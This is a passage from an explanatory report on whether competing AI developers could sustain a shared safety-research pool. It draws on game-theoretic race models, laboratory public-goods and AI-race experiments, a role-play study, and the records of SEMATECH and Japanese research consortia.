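Whether the rivals race also depends on the value of ordinary knowledge. If it is low, a laggard that is far enough behind either gives up on its own or accepts a deal, which the leader offers to avoid the harm from the laggard's failures. If it is in a middle range, the laggard would keep researching however far behind it was, and only a moderate gap prevents a race. If it is very high, no gap prevents a race.

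The model has only two players. A leading AI developer with four rivals at different distances behind it might reach a deal with only one or two of them, and would have to keep racing the rest.

### Deals without full monitoring

In one extension of the model, the laggard can do research in secret. It can't openly use what it discovers, and a failure would expose it, but it keeps receiving the leader's knowledge in the meantime. In some cases cheating pays, so the leader refuses the deal. In others the laggard keeps its promise although nobody can check. This is more likely if transformative AI is many periods away or if failures are frequent or damaging. Even with no chance of being caught, a laggard may decide its own research isn't worth the cost when it gets the leader's discoveries for free.

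In another extension, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so it can't insist on a transfer after each one. Instead, the two agree on a fixed schedule of one unit every few periods. If the leader makes a discovery in one period out of four, a transfer every four periods keeps the gap constant on average. But there is about a 3% chance that the leader discovers nothing for twelve periods. If it started two units ahead, it will then have nothing left to give when the third transfer falls due. The laggard can't tell bad luck from cheating, so the deal collapses. The deal can still be worth making if discoveries are neither too rare nor too frequent, their value is moderate and transformative AI is far enough away.

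Each extension removes monitoring for one side only. If neither side could monitor the other, a deal would presumably be harder to sustain. Stafford and Trager argue that large-scale cheating would be visible anyway, because it requires hiring people and acquiring resources. They also suggest that a little cheating by the laggard could make it more willing to join without deterring the leader.

### What the model leaves out

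The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, lists *The IAEA Solution* among its publications, but the paper is a preliminary draft from July 2022, and some of its results rest on numerical computation. It doesn't model spending on safety, so it can't test Stafford and Trager's expectation that a deal would reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety.

In the model, the leader shares knowledge of how to build AI. A pool that shared only safety methods would not keep a laggard close enough to threaten the leader. If the laggard stopped its own research in return for safety methods, it would fall further behind with each discovery, and the deal could break down in the same way as one based on payments. The model therefore supports trading technology for restraint more than trading safety results for it.

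### When safer technology leads to earlier deployment

Sharing a better safety method makes each launch less dangerous, as long as it doesn't change which systems developers launch or when. A laggard that learns from the leader's tests also avoids repeating the leader's mistakes.

Developers may respond to better safety by launching sooner. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models this response in a race between two states to use a risky technology, such as an AI weapon. Each state has a knowledge level from 1 to 3 and moves up by chance. In each period it can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version is more likely to win the race, but also more likely to cause a disaster for both states. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can use it without danger.

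As in the model by Bova and colleagues, enmity is how bad it is to lose to a rival, on a scale where a disaster is 1.

In one of the paper's examples, enmity is 0.3 and the chance of rising a level is 25% per period. A version one level below the state's limit has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. An attempt has a 50% chance of settling nothing at level 1 and a 5% chance at level 2. The table shows what happens when one state starts at level 2 and the other at level 1. The states' behaviour comes from the paper, and the probabilities in the last column are calculated from its model using these values.

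| Danger each time a state uses its most powerful version | What the states do | Probability that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Both wait; if the laggard catches up, both use a weaker version | 4% |
| 18% | The laggard waits and the leader uses a weaker version; if the laggard catches up, both use their most powerful version | 9% |
| 15% | Both use their most powerful version at once | 16% |
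| 6% | Both use their most powerful version at once | 6% |

Research that cut the danger from 25% to 15% would roughly quadruple the probability of disaster, because the states would respond by being less cautious. Economists call this risk compensation. Once the danger falls below about 17%, the states have no caution left to give up, so any further reduction makes the race safer.

States with higher enmity will use their most powerful versions of the technology at higher levels of danger, so a safety improvement is less likely to change their behaviour and more likely to help. Even so, more enmity never lowers the overall risk in this model and often raises it.

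Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety result until it removes most of the danger, or should work on making a weaker version safer so that states choose it instead. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, their paper and also a preliminary draft, is about weapons that states may hold back for years. A commercial developer that already sells its most capable model differs because its customers benefit from any improvement at once. The paper predicts trouble only when rivals are holding back their riskiest systems, since a partial fix could persuade a developer to release a model that it had been keeping in the laboratory.

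Risk compensation also makes a research pool less valuable to its members. In Gan's model of a race, developers responded to more productive safety research by speeding up, which cancelled about a quarter of the gain. If the same happened in the running example, and any gains from speeding up came at other developers' expense, a unit of research would be worth 0.3 to each developer instead of 0.4. The stable pool would grow from three members to four, but the five developers' total gain would fall from 3.0 to 2.0. If speeding up cancelled half of the benefit, a unit would be worth no more to all five developers combined than it cost.

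### When rivals draw level or learn where they stand

Shared research may also help the laggard catch up. In the example above, with a danger of 25%, the probability of disaster rises from 4% to 9% once the laggard catches up, because both states then start using the technology. With high enmity and a more capable laggard, catching up can instead lower the probability. Such a laggard will gamble on its best version while it is behind, since it has little other chance of winning. Once it has caught up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better.

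Members of a pool also learn how capable their rivals are, at least if they test one another's models. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that states compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut safety drastically to win when they discover they are nearly level. Overall, a race is less risky when every state knows the others' capabilities than when each knows only its own, unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. Decisive races are usually more dangerous, so openness may fail to reduce risk where it is greatest.

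These results conflict on close races between bitter rivals. Stafford and colleagues find that rivals can become more careful when the one behind catches up, while Emery-Xu and colleagues find that they can become less careful when they learn they are level. A developer deciding whether to share with a close competitor can't rely on either result without knowing how much a small lead is worth.

### What faster safety research would change

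A successful pool would speed up safety research for everyone. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) present a model in which the speed of safety research affects whether companies race. They cite a September 2026 call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up.

Two firms each choose how fast to develop their AI, from 0, a pause, to 1, full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research, rises at a fixed speed $g$ between 0 and 1. While the more advanced firm's capability is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If firm $i$ has capability $A_i$ and its rival has $A_j$, firm $i$ earns profits at the rate

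$$e^{\alpha A_i - \beta A_j}$$

where $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. A firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's, but both earn more if both advance together.

The firms may either race at full speed forever or pace, which means moving along the safety threshold at speed $g$ without risk. Suppose the hazard, the rate at which disaster occurs above the threshold, is a constant $\lambda$.

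If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$. Pacing can't last if the hazard is below this figure, since each firm would do better by racing. If one firm slows to speed $g$ while its rival keeps racing, it gives up growth of $(1-g)\alpha$. When the hazard is above this larger figure, a firm does better by slowing down even if its rival races, so racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between the two figures, both racing and pacing are equilibria.

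The table applies these conditions to a hazard of 0.3, with $\alpha$ equal to 2 and $\beta$ equal to 1.

| Speed of safety research, $g$ | Hazard needed for pacing to be possible | Hazard above which racing ends | Result with a hazard of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Racing |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Racing |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Pacing |

A pool that raised the speed from 0.5 to 0.6 would achieve nothing here, because the firms would still race and face the same hazard. Pacing becomes possible at 0.7, and racing stops being an equilibrium above 0.85. Between those speeds, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can get there by slowing down alone, so they would still need to coordinate.

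A constant hazard is a special case, and the hazard more plausibly grows as capability moves further ahead of safety. Faster safety research then makes racing less dangerous, because the leading firm pulls away from the threshold more slowly, so racing may remain attractive however fast safety research becomes. An example keeps the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, sets the discount rate to 3 and lets the hazard rise in proportion to the distance between capability and safety. The paper's formulas then imply that racing remains an equilibrium at every safety speed below 1 if the hazard rises by less than 4 per unit of distance. If it rises by less than 2, lasting pacing is also impossible at every such speed.

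Risk compensation does less harm in this model than in the one by Stafford and colleagues. Firms that race are already at full speed, so they can't respond to better safety by going faster. Firms that pace speed up when $g$ rises, but they stay on the threshold and take no extra risk.

Fudenberg and Koh take the speed of safety research, $g$, as given, so no firm in their model decides whether to pay for it. The payoffs still indicate which firms would want to pay. With a discount rate of 3, raising $g$ from 0.7 to 0.8 increases a pacing firm's payoff by about 4.5%, because safety research limits its growth. A racing firm that faces a constant hazard gains nothing from the same increase. An agreement to pace could therefore give developers a commercial reason to fund a safety pool, which they lack while racing.

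Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. A firm whose capability stays hidden until it deploys a model can race until then without its rival noticing. With $g$ at 0.8 and a delay of half a year, it would gain a lead of about five weeks of work at full speed. When the hazard is moderate, pacing can hold up to some maximum delay and fail beyond it. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to outside evaluators who work inside the company. A pool whose members test one another's unreleased models might shorten the delay in the same way.

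### Results that also improve capabilities

These models treat safety and capability as separate, but much real research advances both, which Blomquist and colleagues call the safety-capability paradox. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the distance between safety and capability, so a shared result that adds equally to both leaves the danger unchanged. A result reduces the danger only if it adds more to safety than to capability.

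Leakage can also undermine a deal if it helps one side more than the other. In Stafford and Trager's example, a deal holds when the laggard is two units of knowledge behind. If joint research let the laggard gain one more unit than the leader, the gap would shrink to one and the laggard would prefer to race.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses research areas by four risks, mainly with the United States and China in mind.

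| Risk of working with a rival | Example |
|---|---|
| It advances AI capabilities in general | Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which improves both safety and performance |
| It helps the rival more than oneself | The rival learns from knowledge or equipment supplied for the joint work |
| It exposes secrets | Tests of whether a model could help someone build biological or nuclear weapons |
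| It gives the rival a chance to do harm | The rival hides a backdoor in jointly built infrastructure |

Developers face much the same risks as states, with trade secrets in place of military secrets. A general advance in capabilities may bother a developer less than a state, since the developer's own products improve too. The developer's main worry is probably that a competitor will gain more than it does.

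Bucknall and colleagues compare four research areas and find two particularly well suited to cooperation: verification mechanisms (technical ways to check that a party is keeping an agreement) and shared protocols (agreed procedures). By the same criteria, developers could probably also agree on risk thresholds, the test results at which a model counts as too dangerous to release, because a threshold reveals little about how anyone builds a model. The case for cooperating on tests is more mixed, because a general test for deception reveals little but a test for weapons knowledge may itself contain dangerous information.

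The paper assesses the risks of cooperation and leaves its benefits to later work, so the areas it considers suitable are not necessarily valuable. Verification and protocols help developers keep agreements and follow good practice, but they don't provide a method for building a model that won't deceive its users. Robert Trager co-wrote this paper, both of the 2022 drafts and the study with Emery-Xu and Park, so the four papers' conclusions are not fully independent.

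If rivals shared research on verification first, riskier exchanges would be easier to agree on later, an advantage that other low-risk research lacks. A laggard that could prove it had stopped its research would be a safer partner for a leader, and firms that could see one another's progress would find it easier to pace themselves.

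## What laboratory experiments show about contributions and thresholds

In the models so far, each party works out which choice benefits it most and then makes that choice. Economists test whether people behave this way by paying volunteers to play simplified versions of the models. In the standard public-goods game, each member of a group receives tokens and decides how many to keep and how many to put into a shared project. As in the running example, each token put into the project pays everyone something but pays the giver less than keeping it would, so a player who cares only about their own earnings gives nothing.

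### Why contributions start high and then fall

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, cite a survey of 12 public goods experiments in which players contributed on average 40–60% of their tokens in the first rounds. But in the last round, 73% of the 1,042 players gave nothing, and many of the others gave almost nothing.

*Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) attributes the fall in contributions over repeated rounds to the many people who are willing to contribute if others do, but want to contribute slightly less than the others. Suppose everyone in a group gives 10 tokens in the first round, then gives 80% of what the others gave in the previous round. By the tenth round each gives only 1.3, although nobody decided to free-ride. Another possible explanation for the fall is that players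 need a few rounds to understand the game.

A voluntary safety pool could shrink in the same way if each developer set its budget slightly below what the others spent last year. An agreement that fixes each member's share in advance would stop this decline if members kept to it.

### Paying to punish free-riders

In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, each contributed token returned 0.4 to every member, as in the running example, but groups had four members instead of five. The players were 112 students who were not studying economics, and each earned about $34 for two hours. They received 20 tokens per round and played ten rounds under ordinary rules and ten with punishment.

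In the punishment rounds, players saw what each of the others had given and could pay to reduce anyone's earnings. One punishment point cost the punisher 1 and took away 10% of the target's earnings for that round, while ten points cost 30 and took away all of them. Since a punisher gets no money back, a player who cares only about money never punishes. If everyone knows this, the option to punish should not change how much players give.

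It changed a great deal. Some players stayed in the same group for all ten rounds, while others joined a new random group each round. The last column of the table, calculated from the rules of the game, leaves out the cost of punishing and being punished, so it overstates what players earned in the punishment rounds.

| Groups | Punishment allowed | Average tokens given, all rounds | Average tokens given, final round | Earnings per player, final round |
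|---|---|---|---|---|
| New each round | No | 3.7 | 1.9 | 21.1 |
| New each round | Yes | 11.5 | 12.3 | 27.4 |
| Fixed | No | 7.5 | 3.2 | 21.9 |
| Fixed | Yes | 17.0 | 18.2 | 30.9 |

In fixed groups, 82.5% of players gave all 20 tokens in the final round with punishment, while 53% of the same people gave nothing in the final round without it. The order of the two conditions mattered little, and contributions jumped as soon as punishment was introduced and fell as soon as it was removed.

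Players mostly punished those who gave less than the rest. In fixed groups, someone who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points, which cut their earnings for that round by about two thirds. Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment to anger, which makes the threat of it credible when self-interest would not. The best evidence for this comes from the groups that changed every round, because a punisher there had almost no chance of meeting the free-rider again.

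A developer could punish a free-riding rival by refusing it computing power or leaving it out of the next joint project. Its board may be less willing than an angry student in an experiment to take revenge at its own expense, though it would also have a practical reason to punish a company that it expects to deal with for years. A pool could write the penalty into its contract so that punishment doesn't depend on anger. Players in the experiments also saw exactly what everyone had given, which is a harder condition to meet. It is realistic for payments to a pool but not for safety work inside a company.

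### Funding targets, refunds and bonuses

In a threshold game, the project pays out only if contributions reach a target. As with a membership threshold, each player has a reason to give if the group would otherwise miss the target. Even so, groups in these experiments have typically reached the target only 40–60% of the time. They give more when the step return is higher. The step return is the group's total benefit from reaching the target divided by the target's cost. In the running example, a pool that funds five units has a step return of 10 divided by 5, or 2.

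Refunds remove the risk of losing money on a project that fails. Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker (1989), in *The Assurance Problem in a Laboratory Market*, compared targets with and without a money-back guarantee and found that the guarantee raised contributions. Some groups still fell short because of what the experimenters called cheap riding, in which members tried to give a little less than their share and hoped others would make up the difference.

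In *Organizing Groups for Collective Action*, Dawes, Orbell and colleagues (1986) tried to find out whether people withhold money because they fear wasting it or because they want others to pay. Each member of a group of seven had $5 to give or keep, and everyone received $10 if enough members gave. Under one rule, givers got their $5 back if the group failed. Under another, those who had kept their $5 lost it if the group succeeded, so they gained nothing by letting others pay. Refunds made little difference, but removing the gain from free-riding clearly raised contributions. A refund costs little and is worth including in a pool's contract, but this result suggests it won't bring in a developer that expects the others to pay.

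A fundraising campaign for computers at the University of Central Florida tested refunds outside the laboratory. Promising donors their money back if the campaign failed raised contributions by about 20%. Telling them that the university already had 67% of the money, rather than 10%, raised contributions nearly sixfold. A charity that wants to start a safety pool might therefore do better to make a large first payment than to guarantee refunds. However, developers with finance departments may respond less to money already raised than individual donors do.

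Dominant assurance contracts refund contributors and also pay them a bonus if the project fails. Cason and Zubrickas (2017), in *Enhancing Fundraising with Refund Bonuses*, tested a bonus that grows with the amount pledged and found that groups reached their target more often with it than without it. This supports Tabarrok's argument that a bonus makes it less likely that nobody signs. It is weaker evidence on whether a developer would refuse in the hope of a second contract, because players in a one-off campaign have no second contract to wait for.

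### Refusing to start without everyone

In theory, a threshold of five fails because four developers would rather go ahead without the fifth than have no pool. Experiments suggest that people are less willing to go ahead without everyone. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (2009), Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl let players in groups of four join an organisation that would make its members contribute. Those who joined saw how many had joined and then voted on whether to go ahead, in effect voting on the minimum membership. A single vote against stopped the organisation from forming.

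In one version the return per token was again 0.4, so three members could gain from an organisation even if the fourth player stayed out. Players often voted down three-member organisations anyway, and most of the organisations that did start included all four. They gave up money to avoid working for a free-rider. If developers felt the same way, one developer's refusal to join would endanger the pool, and the threshold of five would be more credible than the model implies.

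Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2013), in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods*, compared three rules for starting an agreement. The first required everyone to join, and the second required only some of the players. Under the third, the group first tried to get everyone and then tried to form a smaller agreement if that failed, as four developers might write a new contract after the fifth refused. Requiring everyone was the most effective rule because it left nobody outside to free-ride. The weaker requirements did not produce more agreements.

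These results give some support to a pool that requires full membership. But a student who votes down a profitable agreement loses a few dollars, while a company's directors would have to explain to investors why they rejected a worthwhile project because a competitor would benefit too. They might well reject it anyway, for commercial reasons or out of resentment, but we can't tell from the experiments how often that would happen.

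### When nobody knows how much is enough

The players in these games knew the target, but Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty*, also tested groups that didn't. Groups of ten students had to contribute enough to prevent a catastrophe that would cost every member a large part of their earnings. Groups that knew the required amount usually reached it, but those that knew only a wide range for it contributed so little that catastrophe was almost certain. Uncertainty about how much they would lose made little difference.

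For example, suppose a catastrophe would cost each of the five developers 8, and each can pay for up to four units of research at 1 per unit. If everyone knows that ten units will prevent the catastrophe, each developer can pay for two. None of them will cut back, since dropping one unit would save a developer 1 but let the catastrophe happen, which would cost it 8.

If the required amount is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 20, each unit contributed lowers the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, which is worth 0.4 to each developer. These figures match the running example, so uncertainty about the required amount turns the coordination problem back into a prisoner's dilemma in which nobody contributes.

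A small amount of uncertainty does not do this damage. If the developers know that the threshold is between 9 and 12 units, each unit in that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by 25 points and is worth 2 to the developer that pays for it. They can then sustain a total of 12 units, more than when they knew that 10 were enough. In this example, cooperation can survive as long as there are fewer than eight possible thresholds. Barrett and Dannenberg found a similar dividing line in a later experiment, *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), where groups cooperated reliably only if the range was narrow.

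Nobody knows how much safety research would be enough, or whether any definite amount would be. The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments knew the range of possible thresholds and the odds, while AI developers disagree about both. Fear of a catastrophe alone is therefore unlikely to sustain a pool, even if every member is afraid. A contract can set a funding target that everybody knows, but missing that target doesn't cause the catastrophe, so the contract needs some other penalty. Beyond its direct results, research on how to measure danger might give each developer more reason to pay for other safety research, if it narrowed the range of plausible thresholds enough.

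### A race between two players

None of the experiments described so far involved a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers online and asked each to act as a company competing for technological supremacy. They analysed the choices of 338 people, who each received £2 for taking part and could earn a bonus of up to £5.

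In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also gave a higher immediate payoff, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

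The table gives each player's expected points, calculated from the rules, if both always make the same choice in a race of nine rounds, the average length under those rules. The last column shows what players chose from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe choices by players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

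At a maximum risk of 10%, two players do slightly better if both always play Unsafe, but at 90% they lose nearly everything by doing so. The temptation to play Unsafe is still strong, because a single Unsafe choice wins the whole prize against a rival that always plays Safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that choice carries only a 10% risk of a setback and raises the player's expected points from 59 to about 99.

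Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that players would choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, but the players did not. Players' taste for risk, measured with a separate gamble, didn't predict their choices either. The experimenters later added the 10% condition, in which players chose Unsafe significantly more often. However, that condition ran at a different time, and 69% of its players were from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% condition. Nationality didn't predict choices in the statistical analysis, so these differences are more a reason for caution than an explanation of the result.

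The claim in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis that was not in the plan. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind was associated with about 34% higher odds of choosing Unsafe next. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out what the player did in the first round. After a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe, the estimated relationship is reversed, with players who were ahead choosing Unsafe more often. The experiment therefore only weakly supports the idea, common in race models, that players who are behind take risks because they have little hope otherwise.

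The rival's last move predicted behaviour better. In one analysis, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had done so, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. In the analysis planned in advance, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Neither figure proves that players were copying their rivals, since both players' choices also depend on everything that happened earlier in the race.

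If the pattern is real, it resembles the conditional cooperation in public-goods games, and one developer's shortcut could lead other developers to take shortcuts too. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend transparency and monitoring. But their players already saw every move their rival made and still chose Unsafe more than half the time. The experiment also leaves out two features that matter for a pool, because a setback harms only the player who took the risk and there is no safety research to share.

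### Role-playing a longer race

A role-play can include shared research, governments and secret projects, but it gives researchers less control over what happens. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Most sessions had 8 to 12 players. Four teams represented two states and two technology companies, usually from the United States and China. On each turn, a team chose two policy actions and divided its AI research between projects, some of them on safety. It could keep these choices secret. If a team reached the most advanced kind of AI, a dice roll decided whether that AI was safe.

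Company teams often told governments how important safety was while neglecting it themselves. Some ignored safety until the end of the game or tried to get governments to pay for it. In almost every session, the facilitators offered the winning team a chance to delay its system over safety concerns, and no team took it. In the few games where the parties agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, at least one usually broke the agreement.

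The facilitators came to expect that companies and states would not contribute equally to research. They argue that agreements to share safety research are worth having even if some parties free-ride, and that somebody has to pay for what they call the safety commons. They also list reasons why a party may lack safety knowledge that others have. The owner may keep a result secret because sharing it would reveal something about capabilities. A team may ignore published work, lack the skill to apply it, or run out of time to adapt it to a system it wasn't designed for. This agrees with Cohen and Levinthal's point that using other people's research takes effort, and it suggests that a pool needs to start well before the research becomes urgent.

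All of this is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide. There was no comparison group and no payment that depended on players' choices, so nobody can tell which rule caused which behaviour, or what players would have done with money at stake. The rules also push companies to race ahead unless governments intervene. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the three facilitators helped design the game, decided the outcomes of players' actions and then wrote the paper. The facilitators also discussed sessions with one another, so their impressions aren't independent. Written records made after the games cover only 17 of the 43 sessions. A role-play can reveal a problem missing from a model, such as a team that reads the research too late, but it can't show how common that problem would be.

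### From volunteers to companies

Laboratory games match AI developers fairly well in group size, since most use groups of four to ten and only a handful of companies train the most capable models. The games also reproduce the conflict between private and shared gains exactly, because the experimenter sets the payoffs. When the students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment behave differently after a change in the rules, the change is very probably the reason. Such experiments are good at showing that an effect exists. They show that punishment can work among people who gain nothing from punishing, and that a group can miss a target even when everyone would benefit from reaching it.

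The size of a laboratory effect is much less likely to carry over to AI developers. A student who gives away all 20 tokens may be paying only a dollar or so for the satisfaction of behaving well. A developer that funds a large research programme has to justify it to a board, and whoever proposes it is spending other people's money. That probably makes both generosity and revenge rarer than in the laboratory. But companies can make their promises enforceable by contract, whereas most players in public-goods games have no way to bind themselves.

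Companies also remember how their rivals have behaved. Fehr and Gächter hid which player had given what in earlier rounds, so nobody could build a reputation, and everyone knew that the tenth round was the last. Developers know whom they are dealing with and don't know when their dealings will end, both of which should make cooperation easier. But a developer that believes a rival once broke a promise or poached its researchers may refuse an agreement that two strangers in a laboratory would have accepted.

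## What industrial research consortia achieved

For decades, companies have funded research jointly with competitors, so economists can study real firms as well as volunteers. The best-documented American case is SEMATECH, a consortium of chipmakers that spent about $200 million a year on improving chip manufacturing.

### How SEMATECH raised its money

Fourteen companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, formed SEMATECH in 1987, when American chipmakers were losing market share to Japanese ones. According to *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996), each member paid 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. The Department of Defense matched this with up to $100 million a year, just under half of the budget. Members also lent about 220 of the 400 technical staff, for 6 to 30 months each. Several executives said that SEMATECH's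 technology spread most easily through this personal contact, as Cohen and Levinthal's work on absorptive capacity would suggest.

SEMATECH's minimum and maximum dues favoured large firms. A company with sales of $20 million would have paid 5% of its sales, and one with sales of $3 billion only 0.5%. Executives at smaller firms such as Cypress Semiconductor said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year. SEMATECH also refused to admit foreign-owned firms, including Hitachi's American subsidiary.

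At first, SEMATECH withheld its results from outsiders. Equipment makers that developed a machine with its help couldn't sell it to non-members for a year, and members had exclusive use of SEMATECH's own discoveries for two years. Non-members and equipment makers objected so strongly that SEMATECH suspended the sales ban in late 1991, and it dropped the exclusive licences too. Members kept the right to buy new equipment six to nine months before anyone else. In the running example, if results stay useful for two years, a nine-month delay is just enough to keep members from leaving the full pool.

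SEMATECH's members could leave on two years' notice. LSI Logic and Micron Technology announced their withdrawal in January 1992, and Harris followed a year later. They complained that SEMATECH had turned from developing processes for advanced chips to giving money to equipment makers. Its spending on projects with equipment makers had risen from under $30 million to about $130 million in two years. The change also gave members less to lose by leaving, because former members could buy the improved equipment a few months after current members. A safety pool could lose members in the same way if it changed its research agenda after they joined.

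### Less duplication or less research

Irwin and Klenow estimated how membership in SEMATECH affected firms' research spending, including their dues. They used the accounts of 71 American firms from 1970 to 1993, including six of the 14 members. They compared research spending as a share of sales, allowing for each firm's usual level, its spending the year before, its age and industry-wide changes. Membership lowered the share by between 1.0 and 1.8 percentage points. Taking 1.4 as a rough middle value, they calculated that members spent about $300 million less in 1991 than they would have without the consortium, a reduction equal to 9% of the industry's research spending.

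The simple averages help to explain what this means.

| | Research spending before 1988, share of sales | Research spending from 1988, share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH members | 10.5% | 11.4% |
| Non-members | 7.4% | 11.3% |

Members' spending rose after SEMATECH began, but non-members' spending rose much more. The $300 million is therefore a shortfall relative to other firms. If SEMATECH's results encouraged non-members to do more research of their own, their extra spending accounts for some of that shortfall.

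Irwin and Klenow interpret the shortfall as a saving. If 14 companies would each have tested the same new machine, SEMATECH could test it once and nobody would know any less. In their simplest model, a dollar spent by SEMATECH replaces $\theta$ dollars of each member's own research. If members are identical, pay the full 1% and receive a full government match, their total spending falls by

$$(28\theta - 1)\% \text{ of sales}$$

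The 28 is 14 members times two, because the government matches each dollar of dues, and the 1 is the dues themselves. A fall of 1.4% gives a $\theta$ of about 0.086. Each dollar SEMATECH spent would have replaced about 9 cents of research at each of 14 companies, or about $1.20 in total, well below the twofold return in the running example. The government's match made SEMATECH a much better deal for members, who saved about $2.40 for every dollar of dues.

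But members might instead have cut back on worthwhile research. Flamm and Wang point out in *SEMATECH Revisited* that firms that plan their research together may do less of it if spillovers are small, as in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model. Customers would then lose improvements that competition would have produced.

Data on profits and productivity don't settle the question. If members had simply saved money, their profits should have risen by about 1.4% of sales. Irwin and Klenow estimate a rise of 5 to 7 percentage points, which is too large for savings alone to explain. Other changes may have raised profits too, since the dollar had fallen, a trade agreement had limited Japanese competition, and the market was moving from memory chips to microprocessors. Their productivity estimates are too imprecise to help. Irwin and Klenow also asked all 14 members about their research spending, and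 five answered. Three said that joining hadn't changed their total research spending, and two said they could spend less because their research had become more efficient, but a company that had cut useful research would have been unlikely to say so.

The estimate is also shaky. Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data but couldn't reproduce many of the published results, and they found that the tables had swapped the figures for sales and assets. When they reran the analysis, membership had practically no effect if every firm counted equally, and lowered spending by 1.5 points if larger firms counted for more. They then added 46 firms and five more years of data, which made the estimates less precise. They conclude that SEMATECH probably reduced its members' spending somewhat, but that this doesn't show what kind of research it replaced.

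The members' later behavior is more convincing evidence that SEMATECH was useful to them. After government funding ended in 1996, they kept paying, and contributed more than they had before. The consortium later admitted foreign companies and became International SEMATECH, with eight American members and five foreign ones. Membership was evidently worth its price without a subsidy, which is consistent with either interpretation.

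Like SEMATECH's founders, AI developers are a small group of rivals with large research budgets. But SEMATECH worked on manufacturing, which every member had to pay for anyway. Sharing saves money only on work that developers would otherwise do separately, such as building similar tests for dangerous capabilities, but a pool is most needed for research that none of them would have funded.

### Evidence from Japanese consortia

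SEMATECH was partly a response to Japan, where the government had been sponsoring research consortia since 1959. Sakakibara, in *Strategic Research Partnerships in Japan*, counts 237 of them up to 1992, with 1,171 participating companies. The most famous, the VLSI project on integrated circuits, included all the major Japanese chipmakers and spent 130 billion yen between 1975 and 1985, of which the government paid 22%. After 1961, companies generally had to join a consortium to receive a large research subsidy, which gave them another reason to take part.

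Branstetter and Sakakibara (1997), in *Japanese Research Consortia*, found that companies that joined consortia often spent more on research and got more out of it. According to Sakakibara, one additional project a year raised a company's patents per dollar of research by 4% to 8%.

Sakakibara's distinction between sharing costs and sharing skills may explain why research spending rose in Japan but apparently fell at SEMATECH. Companies with similar skills tend to join a consortium to share costs, while companies from different industries join to learn from one another and need their own research teams to use what they learn. AI developers have similar skills, so a pool would probably save them money on common work without leading them to do more research of their own.

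A second study, Branstetter and Sakakibara's *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, examined about 145 consortia formed between 1980 and 1992. Officials at the Japanese Patent Office matched each consortium's goals to classes of patents. The study then compared members' patents in those classes before, during and after the project with those of similar firms outside it. In the comparison that best allows for lasting differences between firms, members gained only about 5% in patents.

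Some kinds of consortium did better than others. The table gives the percentage change in members' patents for a one-standard-deviation increase in each consortium feature, calculated from the published estimates.

| Feature | Change in patents | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Members do research in similar technologies | 14% more | Positive in every version of the analysis |
| Members sell in the same markets | 8% fewer | Not significant in the most demanding versions |
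| The research is more basic | About a third more | Consistent, but based on managers' ratings of 53 consortia |

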